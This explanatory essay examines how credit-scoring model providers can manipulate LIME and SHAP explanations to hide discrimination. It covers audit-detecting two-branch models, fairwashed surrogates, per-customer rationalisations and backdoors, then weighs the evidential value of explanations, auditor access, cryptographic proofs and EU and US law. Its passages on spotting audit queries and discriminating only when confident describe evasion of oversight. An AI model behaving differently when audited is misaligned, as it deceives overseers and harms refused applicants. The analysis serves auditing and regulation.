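A provider that knows about these checks can respond in several ways. It can train its detector on the auditor's generator, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's prepared attacker did. It can choose a decoy that correlates with race instead of a random one, so that decisions on artificial records differ less from those on neighbouring records. It can also discriminate only when its detector is very confident. On COMPAS, a cautious provider that had prepared for LIME's forest copies would have applied the biased rule to 14% of defendants, which makes the deception harder to find but gives up most of the discrimination.

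Realistic queries don't help if the provider can recognise the audit in some other way. Thousands of applications that arrive within an hour from one account, or that differ in only one or two values, look unusual even if each is plausible by itself.

To get past a detector, the auditor has to know the real data at least as well as the provider does. She usually starts at a disadvantage, because the bank sees every application and she may have only a few hundred. She needs records from the same population with the same columns, and she needs to know the rules that connect those columns, such as the tax rate. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to a sensitive model's training data, but that would help only if the bank could not select or edit the records first.

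She also needs enough records of each kind of person. If her sample contains only three self-employed women over sixty, their nearest neighbours will mostly be people in quite different situations. A generator may then produce poor copies of these women, and the neighbour comparison may flag an ordinary decision as abnormal or miss a deceptive one. She may have to collect more records for such a group before she can rely on either method.

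## What an explanation can prove in an audit

An auditor who lacks the records for these checks may have little to go on except the explanations that the provider supplies. Suppose a bank explains its refusals to her, and neither sex nor race is among the main reasons. The argument against treating such an innocent explanation as evidence of fairness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An innocent explanation is evidence that a model is fair only if fair models produce it more often than biased ones do.
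2. A provider who can manipulate explanations can make a biased model produce innocent ones about as often as a fair model does.
3. An innocent explanation from such a provider is therefore little evidence of fairness.

The first premise applies to evidence of any kind. If every athlete passes a drug test, including those who took the drug, a pass doesn't show that an athlete is clean.

How much an innocent explanation is worth depends on how many biased providers manipulate theirs. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of models are biased. An innocent explanation appears for 95% of fair models, for 10% of biased models that their providers explain honestly, and for 90% of biased models whose providers manipulate. If m is the share of biased providers who manipulate, the chance that a model with an innocent explanation is biased is

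$$\frac{0.3\,(0.1+0.8m)}{0.3\,(0.1+0.8m)+0.7\times 0.95}$$

The table's last column gives the chance of bias after a damaging explanation, meaning one that names sex or race as a main reason.

| Biased providers who manipulate | Chance of bias after an innocent explanation | Chance of bias after a damaging explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| All | 29% | 46% |

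Without an explanation, the auditor would put the chance that a model is biased at 30%. If all biased providers manipulate their explanations, an innocent explanation lowers that chance only to 29%. If she clears every model whose chance of bias is below 10%, an innocent explanation is enough to clear a model only when fewer than about 18% of biased providers manipulate theirs, and she doesn't know the real share.

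*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. If the law presumes bias until the provider shows otherwise, an explanation that lowers the chance of bias from 30% to 29% can't meet that burden. If the law presumes fairness, the burden falls on the challenger, so the provider doesn't need the explanation.

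### How far the second premise holds

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, fairwashed logistic regression surrogates with less than half the real model's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on the marketing data and 81% on COMPAS. The fairness requirement reduced their fidelity only slightly, so an auditor comparing their fidelity with that of honest surrogates would see hardly any difference.

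SHAP was harder to deceive. In Slack and colleagues' test on COMPAS with two decoy features, the attack removed race from the top rank for only 67% of defendants. If all biased providers manipulate their explanations, replacing the invented 90% with 67% lowers the chance of bias after an innocent explanation from 29% to 23%. The explanation is then some evidence against bias, but not enough to clear a model.

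Manipulation also has drawbacks for the provider, which may keep it rare. Dimanov and colleagues' retraining lowered accuracy, and the models built to deceive SHAP had to discriminate somewhat less. Explanation shopping is much easier, because the bank only has to run LIME again. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider has a reason to explain truthfully if it expects a long relationship with people who can test its explanations. A supervisor who returns every year may be in that position, but a refused applicant usually isn't.

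It is unknown how many providers manipulate their explanations. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) cites a real case that comes close, a study of the button Facebook uses to tell users why they are seeing an advertisement. The study found these explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading. It suggested that a malicious provider could use such gaps to hide its real reasons, but it did not find that Facebook had done so.

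A damaging explanation is more reliable evidence than a favorable one, because a provider has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself. But it also becomes less reliable as more biased providers manipulate their explanations. If they all do, more than half of the damaging explanations in the example are errors about fair models. Fair providers could use the same techniques to remove those errors. If they reduced the error rate from 5% of fair models to 1%, a model with a damaging explanation would again have an 81% chance of being biased.

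Proxies are another source of error, because conditional Shapley values can attribute part of a prediction to race when the model uses only a postcode that correlates with race. A damaging explanation is therefore a good reason to test whether the model uses the feature it highlights, but it isn't proof that the model does.

### One explanation sent to one customer

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. They prove that a customer can't tell from a single explanation whether the provider discriminates, even if every explanation must be true of her and fit the decision she received.

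Suppose a bank refuses women who earn less than 40 thousand and men who earn less than 30 thousand. When a woman who earns 34 thousand applies, the bank refuses her, then looks for a rule that ignores sex but gives the same result. It tells her that it refuses anyone who earns less than 40 thousand. When a man who earns 34 thousand applies, the bank approves him and tells him that it approves anyone who earns at least 30 thousand. Such rules are easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore sex give any particular applicant the decision she received.

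Le Merrer and Trédan show how to build the rule automatically for a decision tree. The provider deletes every question about a protected feature and keeps the branch that the customer followed. This is a form of fairwashing that uses a new surrogate for each person.

The two applicants above form what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. They are alike in every legitimate feature and differ only in protected ones, but they received different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if its decisions depend on protected features, so finding one proves discrimination. Searching without finding one is weaker evidence that the model doesn't discriminate, because an untested pair could still be incoherent.

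They measured how often such pairs turn up in the German Credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks and treated employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign nationality as protected. For each of 50 people, they replaced the protected values with those of the other 49. Replacing all four at once changed 4.25% of the decisions, and replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. If a share p of such swaps changes the decision and the swaps are independent, the number of swaps needed for a 99% chance of finding a pair is

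$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives about 106 swaps for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status. (Le Merrer and Trédan print 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.)

They conclude that the deception is hard to detect in practice. That is true for a single customer, who can't submit a hundred applications and whom the bank may block if she tries. But 106 swaps are very little work for an auditor who can query the model freely. If a higher income never hurts an application, she can also search more efficiently than at random, by halving the range with each query until she finds the lowest income at which the bank approves a woman. Seven queries narrow a range of 128 thousand to 1 thousand. Fourteen are therefore enough to find the thresholds for a woman and an otherwise identical man, and to reveal the difference between 40 and 30 thousand.

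None of these searches uses the explanations, because an incoherent pair consists only of applications and decisions.

### A claim that no explainer could ever certify fairness

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further, claiming that explanation methods that only query a model are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" and that better algorithms can't change this. Procedural fairness here means that a model applies the same reasoning to every group. The paper defines explanations as fair if people with the same relevant features get the same distribution of explanations in every protected group. Its proposition states that for any query-only method there are two models, one fair by this definition and one unfair, for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations.

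The paper sketches a proof, and the sketch doesn't work. It changes an unfair model's answers to the auditor's queries until they match a fair model's, so that both models produce the same explanations. But under the definition, fairness depends on the explanations, so two models that give every person the same explanation are either both fair or both unfair. The proposition as worded requires only that the two collections of explanations match overall, which could happen if the models gave the same explanations to different people. An auditor who knew which explanation each person received could then tell the models apart.

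The sketch also assumes that the model can distinguish the auditor's queries from real applications. It could do so with the usual copies made by LIME and, less reliably, with those made by SHAP. But if the auditor submits a record identical to a real applicant's, and the model receives only that record, its answer has to match the real decision.

An auditor who tests a model on only some of its possible inputs cannot rule out that it discriminates on the others. This limit applies to every check by queries, including a search for incoherent pairs, and not just to explanations. It does not apply if the auditor can try every input. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are only 1,024 different applications, and an auditor who tested every one would know for certain whether any decision depended on sex. Real models usually have far too many possible inputs to try them all.

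### What more access would add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes levels of access by how much of the system the auditor can examine. The table applies these levels to a bank's model and adds the case in which the auditor has only explanations.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the provider | Whether they contradict each other or the decisions | Whether they describe the model in use |
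| Queries (black-box) | The decision on any application she makes up | What happens on applications she doesn't try |
| Some internal values, such as probabilities (grey-box) | How close a decision was | Most of how the model reached it |
| Weights (white-box) | The exact function, including its gradients | Why the provider built it that way |
| Code, training data and internal tests (outside-the-box) | What the provider aimed for in training | How the finished model behaves |

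The two papers on access take compatible positions, although they seem to disagree. Cen and Alur call queries the minimum for a meaningful audit, because queries test the finished model, while the same training data and procedure can produce many different models. Query tests also still work when the bank replaces a random forest with a neural network. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

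An auditor checking for manipulated explanations benefits most from access to the model's weights when the deception depends on rare inputs. She is unlikely to guess the sticker that triggers a backdoor, but gradients let her search for it systematically, though she may not find it. In a simple linear model, she can see the deception in the weights themselves, as with the bank that gave a duplicate tax column a large negative weight. A provider worried about trade secrets can let her run any computation on the weights without letting her copy them, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

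Training records can reveal intent. Heo and colleagues' attack adds a term for the explanations to the training loss, and Pruthi and colleagues' attack uses a list of forbidden words. Neither has an obvious use in an honest lending model, and both would appear in the training code. In an example from Cen and Alur, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the objective could have asked about that weight at the start.

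At every level, the bank could give the auditor something other than what it uses for customers. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the bank answers her queries with the deployed model and doesn't replace it afterwards. She can test the first condition by resubmitting past applications and comparing the answers with the recorded decisions. If the model answering her queries disagrees with the deployed model on 5% of applicants, a random sample of 90 applications has a 99% chance of including at least one disagreement. This test works only if the records are genuine and the bank hasn't legitimately updated its model since those decisions.

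She could also apply through the ordinary channel without disclosing the audit. Anti-discrimination groups do this at club doors with testers who differ only in skin colour, and researchers do it on online platforms with programmed accounts that imitate users. This tests the deployed system directly, but it would be difficult if the bank verifies identity.

### Testing the decisions

An outcome test can compare approval rates between groups or compare decisions on applications that differ only in a protected feature. New York City's Local Law 144 requires the first comparison for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor has to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, normally from past decisions.

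Suppose a bank approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. The women's approval rate is 67% of the men's, below the 80% that Le Merrer and Trédan cite as a common American threshold for discrimination. The 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 applicants in each group, the margin would be 30 points, and the same rates would be weak evidence of a real difference.

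Missing data can make the groups that small. The New York rules don't allow auditors to infer race or sex, so people who didn't state theirs drop out of the corresponding comparison. The rules also let the employer leave out periods of past data if it discloses the omission, which gives it some room to choose the evidence.

Equal approval rates don't prove equal treatment. Suppose a bank adds 8 points to every man's score, and the women who apply would otherwise average 8 points more than the men. If scores are equally spread in both groups, the approval rates are the same, although a woman must earn 8 more points than a man to be approved. Changing only the entry for sex would reveal this penalty, but it would miss a model that ignores sex and penalises part-time work. Comparing approval rates might catch that model, so an auditor needs both tests. Even then, a gap in approval rates may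 have a legitimate cause, such as the strength required for heavy lifting in hiring for a manual job.

Approval rates have an advantage over any evidence that relies on queries because they come from decisions the bank actually made. If the list of decisions is complete and correct, the rates describe the deployed system, including any changes staff made to the model's recommendations. However, they cover only past decisions.

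### Explainers the auditor runs and models she can read

An auditor with query access can run LIME or SHAP herself and choose the method, settings and random seed, so the bank can't choose them to get a convenient result. If she also draws the background data, the bank can't select that either. The bank could still deceive her with a model built to fool the method, or by answering her queries with a different model from the one it uses.

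Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model no longer needs explanations. This is convincing when she already suspects a particular feature. But if a model has 200 columns and she doesn't know which might stand in for race, changing each one for many applicants takes a lot of queries and tells her little about combinations of columns. She can use attributions to decide where to look first, but she should confirm what she finds by testing the model's decisions, and she shouldn't rule out a feature because its score is low.

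A regulator could instead require a model that people can read, such as a short rule list or a points table. The bank then doesn't need a separate explanation, because people can see the reasons in the model itself. Showing people the model can change their judgment, as it did for Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students, most of whom rejected the biased model when they saw it directly.

A readable model is also easier to check against decisions than a surrogate is. A surrogate can differ from the real model in 10% of cases and still count as good, but if the bank claims that the published rules are its model, one unexplained mismatch disproves the claim. If the bank secretly uses another model that matches the rules in 90% of cases, an auditor who checks 44 randomly chosen decisions has a 99% chance of finding a mismatch.

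*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* rates readable models as able to satisfy four of its five requirements for fair explanations and to partly satisfy the fifth. These ratings are based on the models' design, not an experiment. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them against an opponent. The bank with the tax column gives some reason for doubt. Its model is a weighted sum of three features, which is about as readable as a model can be, yet its weights could easily make gender look unimportant. Readability helps only if the columns have separate meanings and somebody checks how they are correlated.

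### Proof that the explanation was computed correctly

A bank that refuses to publish its model may still be able to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two cryptographic tools for this. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, so the bank can't change them later unnoticed. It then gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof that a computation used those weights correctly, which also keeps the weights hidden.

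The customer sends her application and a random number. The bank returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that covers each step:

- The bank derived LIME's altered copies from the customer's random number combined with one that it had fixed in advance. Neither side controls the result, so the bank can't rerun LIME until sex disappears.
- The committed model produced the answers for those copies.
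- The linear model in the explanation is close to the best fit.

The last step avoids repeating the whole fitting procedure inside the proof. Let ℓ(w) be the error that LIME minimises, including its penalty for complexity, for the linear model w that the bank reports. Let w* be the best possible linear model. Optimisation theory gives a second function g whose permitted values never exceed the minimum error ℓ(w*). The bank supplies one such value g(u, v), and the customer's software checks that

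$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\;\le\;\ell(w)-g(u,v)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The bank's fit is then within ε of the best one, although nobody had to compute the best one inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on the census data, German Credit and another credit data set, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For neural networks, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof on a server with 64 processors. The customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision, and explains the model there, took almost five minutes.

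These times are practical for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units, and each forest had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof system required, reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. The experiments don't show how long a proof would take for the much larger models a bank might use.

The proof also doesn't show that the explanation accurately reflects how the model made the decision. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a model so that LIME gives a harmless-looking explanation, then correctly prove that LIME produced it. Slack and colleagues' two-branch models would pass, because LIME does name the decoy when run on them. A customer might even trust the false explanation more because it comes with a proof. As a remedy, Yadav and colleagues point to proofs of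 training, which would show that the committed weights came from a stated training procedure. These could expose a hidden penalty on explanations, but not a tax column that the bank openly included.

The commitment may be more valuable than the explanation, because it can show which model the bank is using. An auditor could test the committed model for discrimination, and each customer could later verify that her own decision came from the same weights. All customers have to check the same published commitment, or the bank could use one model for men and another for women, with valid proofs for both. Proving a decision should also take much less computation than proving a LIME explanation, because it requires one run of the model instead of about 300.

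## What laws and supervisors require of explanations

A bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons and give its supervisor documentation of the model. If the applicant disputes the refusal, the bank may also have to give evidence to an authority or a court. The woman who earned 34 thousand and owed 10 thousand scored 24 at a bank that required 30 and added 8 points for men. Suppose the bank has since altered its model so that LIME and SHAP rank her income and debt first and leave sex out of the main reasons, and that it sends her this list.

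### The procedure "actually applied"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A decision can still fall under these rules when it relies on a score bought from another company. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

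In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was untrue. The judgment deals with stated reasons that don't fit the decision, though it doesn't mention LIME, SHAP or deliberate manipulation.

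The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her only a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. An attribution is short and readable, so its form could be suitable. But if the real assessment differed from the one with equal weights, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real one reached its result.

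By that standard, the bank's list very probably breaches the GDPR. The bank could reply that SHAP correctly describes the deployed function, as it does for the two-branch models of Slack and colleagues. But the right concerns how the bank used this woman's data to reach her result, and for real applicants those models decide by the protected feature. A surrogate has the more basic problem that it is not the procedure the bank applied, even if it was built honestly and matches the bank's decisions in 90% of cases.

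The judgment is less clear about explanations that are true but selective. The Court wrote that the Austrian court could accept information on how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bank could then tell the woman that she would have got the loan with an income of 40 thousand, without mentioning sex. However, the Court also requires that she be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used. A list of the model's columns would show her that sex is one of them, so it would be more useful to her than the manipulated attribution. A single counterfactual without such a list probably does not meet this requirement, but the Court does not say how many changes a company has to report.

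Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's data. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

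An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With these, she could have checked the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement, so a customer may get only a readable account while the authority or court sees the material needed to test it. Under this procedure, they see that material only if the company claims that the information is protected. If a bank sends a plausible but false explanation and claims no secret, nobody has an obvious reason to look further.

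### A second European right, with uncertain dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit assessment. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify an explanation method or mention manipulation, but an explanation that got the main elements wrong would be hard to call meaningful.

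The organisation that uses the system owes this explanation. The Act calls that organisation the deployer and the developer the provider, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. If a contractor secretly built the deception into a model that the bank bought, the bank would still owe the woman an explanation.

The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc questioned what it would add if the GDPR already contained such a right. The Act most likely extends the right to cases where a loan officer considers a score along with other information and makes the decision herself, since the GDPR right is limited to automated decisions.

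It is unclear whether Article 86 affects banks yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that article applies.

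The bank could also rely on the rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules start, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. A private bank that introduces its scoring model before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

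### The principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. A ranked list of features suits this requirement well.

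In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they still had to give specific reasons for their decisions when they used machine learning. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot state why it refused someone. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate them. This warning applied to LIME and SHAP, and a lender that had manipulated its explanations could hardly claim to have validated them.

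The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the NCLC's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give applicants the principal reasons, and a letter that names income when the main reason was sex does not meet that requirement. A court could conclude this from the regulation's wording without the circular.

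It may be harder to establish which reason was the main one. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 40 thousand and owe 10 thousand on average, and half of them are men. Compared with this background, the woman's attributions are −6 for income, −4 for sex and 0 for debt. Compared with men with the same average income and debt, they are −6 for income and −8 for sex. The sentence quoted from Regulation B does not specify which comparison to use. A bank that used the first comparison and gave only one reason could name income without falsifying anything, so a regulator would have a stronger case if the bank had altered the model or selected the background data to mislead.

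### What a supervisor expects to see

A bank's supervisor wants to know whether the bank understands and controls its models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed guidelines on this from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but gives only its authors' views. They found that few of the guidelines mention explainability by name. The guidelines do require banks to document a model's assumptions, logic and limits, and to have people who did not develop it check that it is sound. An attribution can't meet these requirements by itself, because it describes single predictions and doesn't show how the bank built the model.

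The paper warns that small changes in the input can produce drastically different explanations, that explanations may not match the model's decision, and that misleading ones can look plausible. It also cites Bordt and colleagues on the risk of manipulation. However, it mistakenly says that LIME gives higher weights to risk factors whose changes leave the output similar. LIME actually gives more weight to altered copies of the input that are close to the original. This mistake supports the paper's advice that supervisors train their staff to understand what banks submit.

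Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks use several explanation methods, test often whether results are stable and repeatable, and monitor the model's outputs. These remedies suit honest banks better than dishonest ones. Using several methods would catch a bank that had prepared to fool only one, but repeating the explanation would not expose a two-branch model, because its false explanations are stable.

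Another of their proposals would let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs much better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as human oversight. Banks could then admit that a model is hard to explain, which could reduce the temptation to manipulate or invent explanations.

Insurance supervisors have gone further in recommending particular tools. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested in July 2025 that insurers could use complex systems if they also used tools such as Shapley values or LIME and kept the tools' limits in mind. In one of its examples, the insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She would probably take these as facts about her premium, although using different background data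 in the calculation could change all three percentages.

Banks may also know too little about a model to notice that someone else has manipulated it. In a 2024 survey cited in the paper, half of the British financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Under the Emirati guidelines, a bought model is unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The American guidance of 2011 allows banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and observing the output. Such tests could reveal the 8 points for men even if the explanation did not show them.

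### Who would have to prove that the list is false

The woman has little chance of showing by herself that the bank's list is false, and her chances of getting help depend on the law that applies.

| Rules | Would the false list break them? | Who would have to show it? | What could they examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Very probably | The applicant starts the case, and an authority or court can investigate | She sees her data and the explanation, while they can demand the model and other records |
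| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, if the article already covers the model | The applicant or a national authority | Documentation kept under the Act, much of it not compulsory before December 2027 |
| US credit law | Yes, if it hides a principal reason | The applicant in a lawsuit, or a public agency | She has the letter, and the model if a court orders its disclosure |
| Supervisors' guidance | It would breach good practice, but the applicant gains no claim from it | The bank must satisfy its supervisor | The model, its documentation and the validators' reports |

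The GDPR gives her the best position of the four. It requires companies to demonstrate that they process data transparently, and it lets supervisory authorities demand all the information they need for their work. But the Dun & Bradstreet judgment leaves open who has the burden of proof when a customer disputes an explanation. The process can also take years. The Austrian court order that the customer in that case was trying to enforce dated from October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled.

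Under the AI Act, a public body that enforces non-discrimination law can get documentation through the authority that supervises the system. The Omnibus also introduces fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. That office mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems in very large online platforms, so a national authority would normally supervise a bank's scoring model.

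Once an authority can query the real model, it can use the same test to reveal the discrimination and prove that the list left out something that decided her case.

### False assurance or liability for false reasons

One objection to explanation duties is that they produce documents that reassure people without informing them. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider take up this problem in *Explainable AI Policy*, whose subtitle calls for a challenge to post hoc explanations. They note that explainability matters partly because it supports a person's right to an explanation. If a bank can satisfy that right with a manipulated list of reasons, the applicant may be worse off than if she had received none, because she no longer suspects anything.

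The opposing view is that a bank takes a legal risk when it puts its reasons for a credit decision in writing. If the reasons later turn out to be false, the bank has committed a second violation and left written evidence of it. The CFPB explained that Congress expected the requirement to give reasons to discourage lenders from discriminating. Written reasons also let applicants correct mistakes in their data or improve their credit.

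That second violation matters most when the hidden reason is legal. Suppose the bank had refused the woman mainly because of her phone's brand, which it could legally consider. She would have no discrimination claim, but the bank would still have broken its duty to give the real reason. An outcome test comparing men and women might find no disparity, so her right to a true explanation could be the only legal basis for challenging the refusal.

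Liability deters false explanations more strongly the more likely it is that someone will check them. A bank risks little by giving a false explanation if only the applicant will read it, but has good reason to tell the truth if it expects an authority to query its model and compare the answers with its letters to applicants. A legislator who wants honest explanations should therefore give an authority the power to test them without waiting for a complaint, because a deceived applicant is unlikely to make one.
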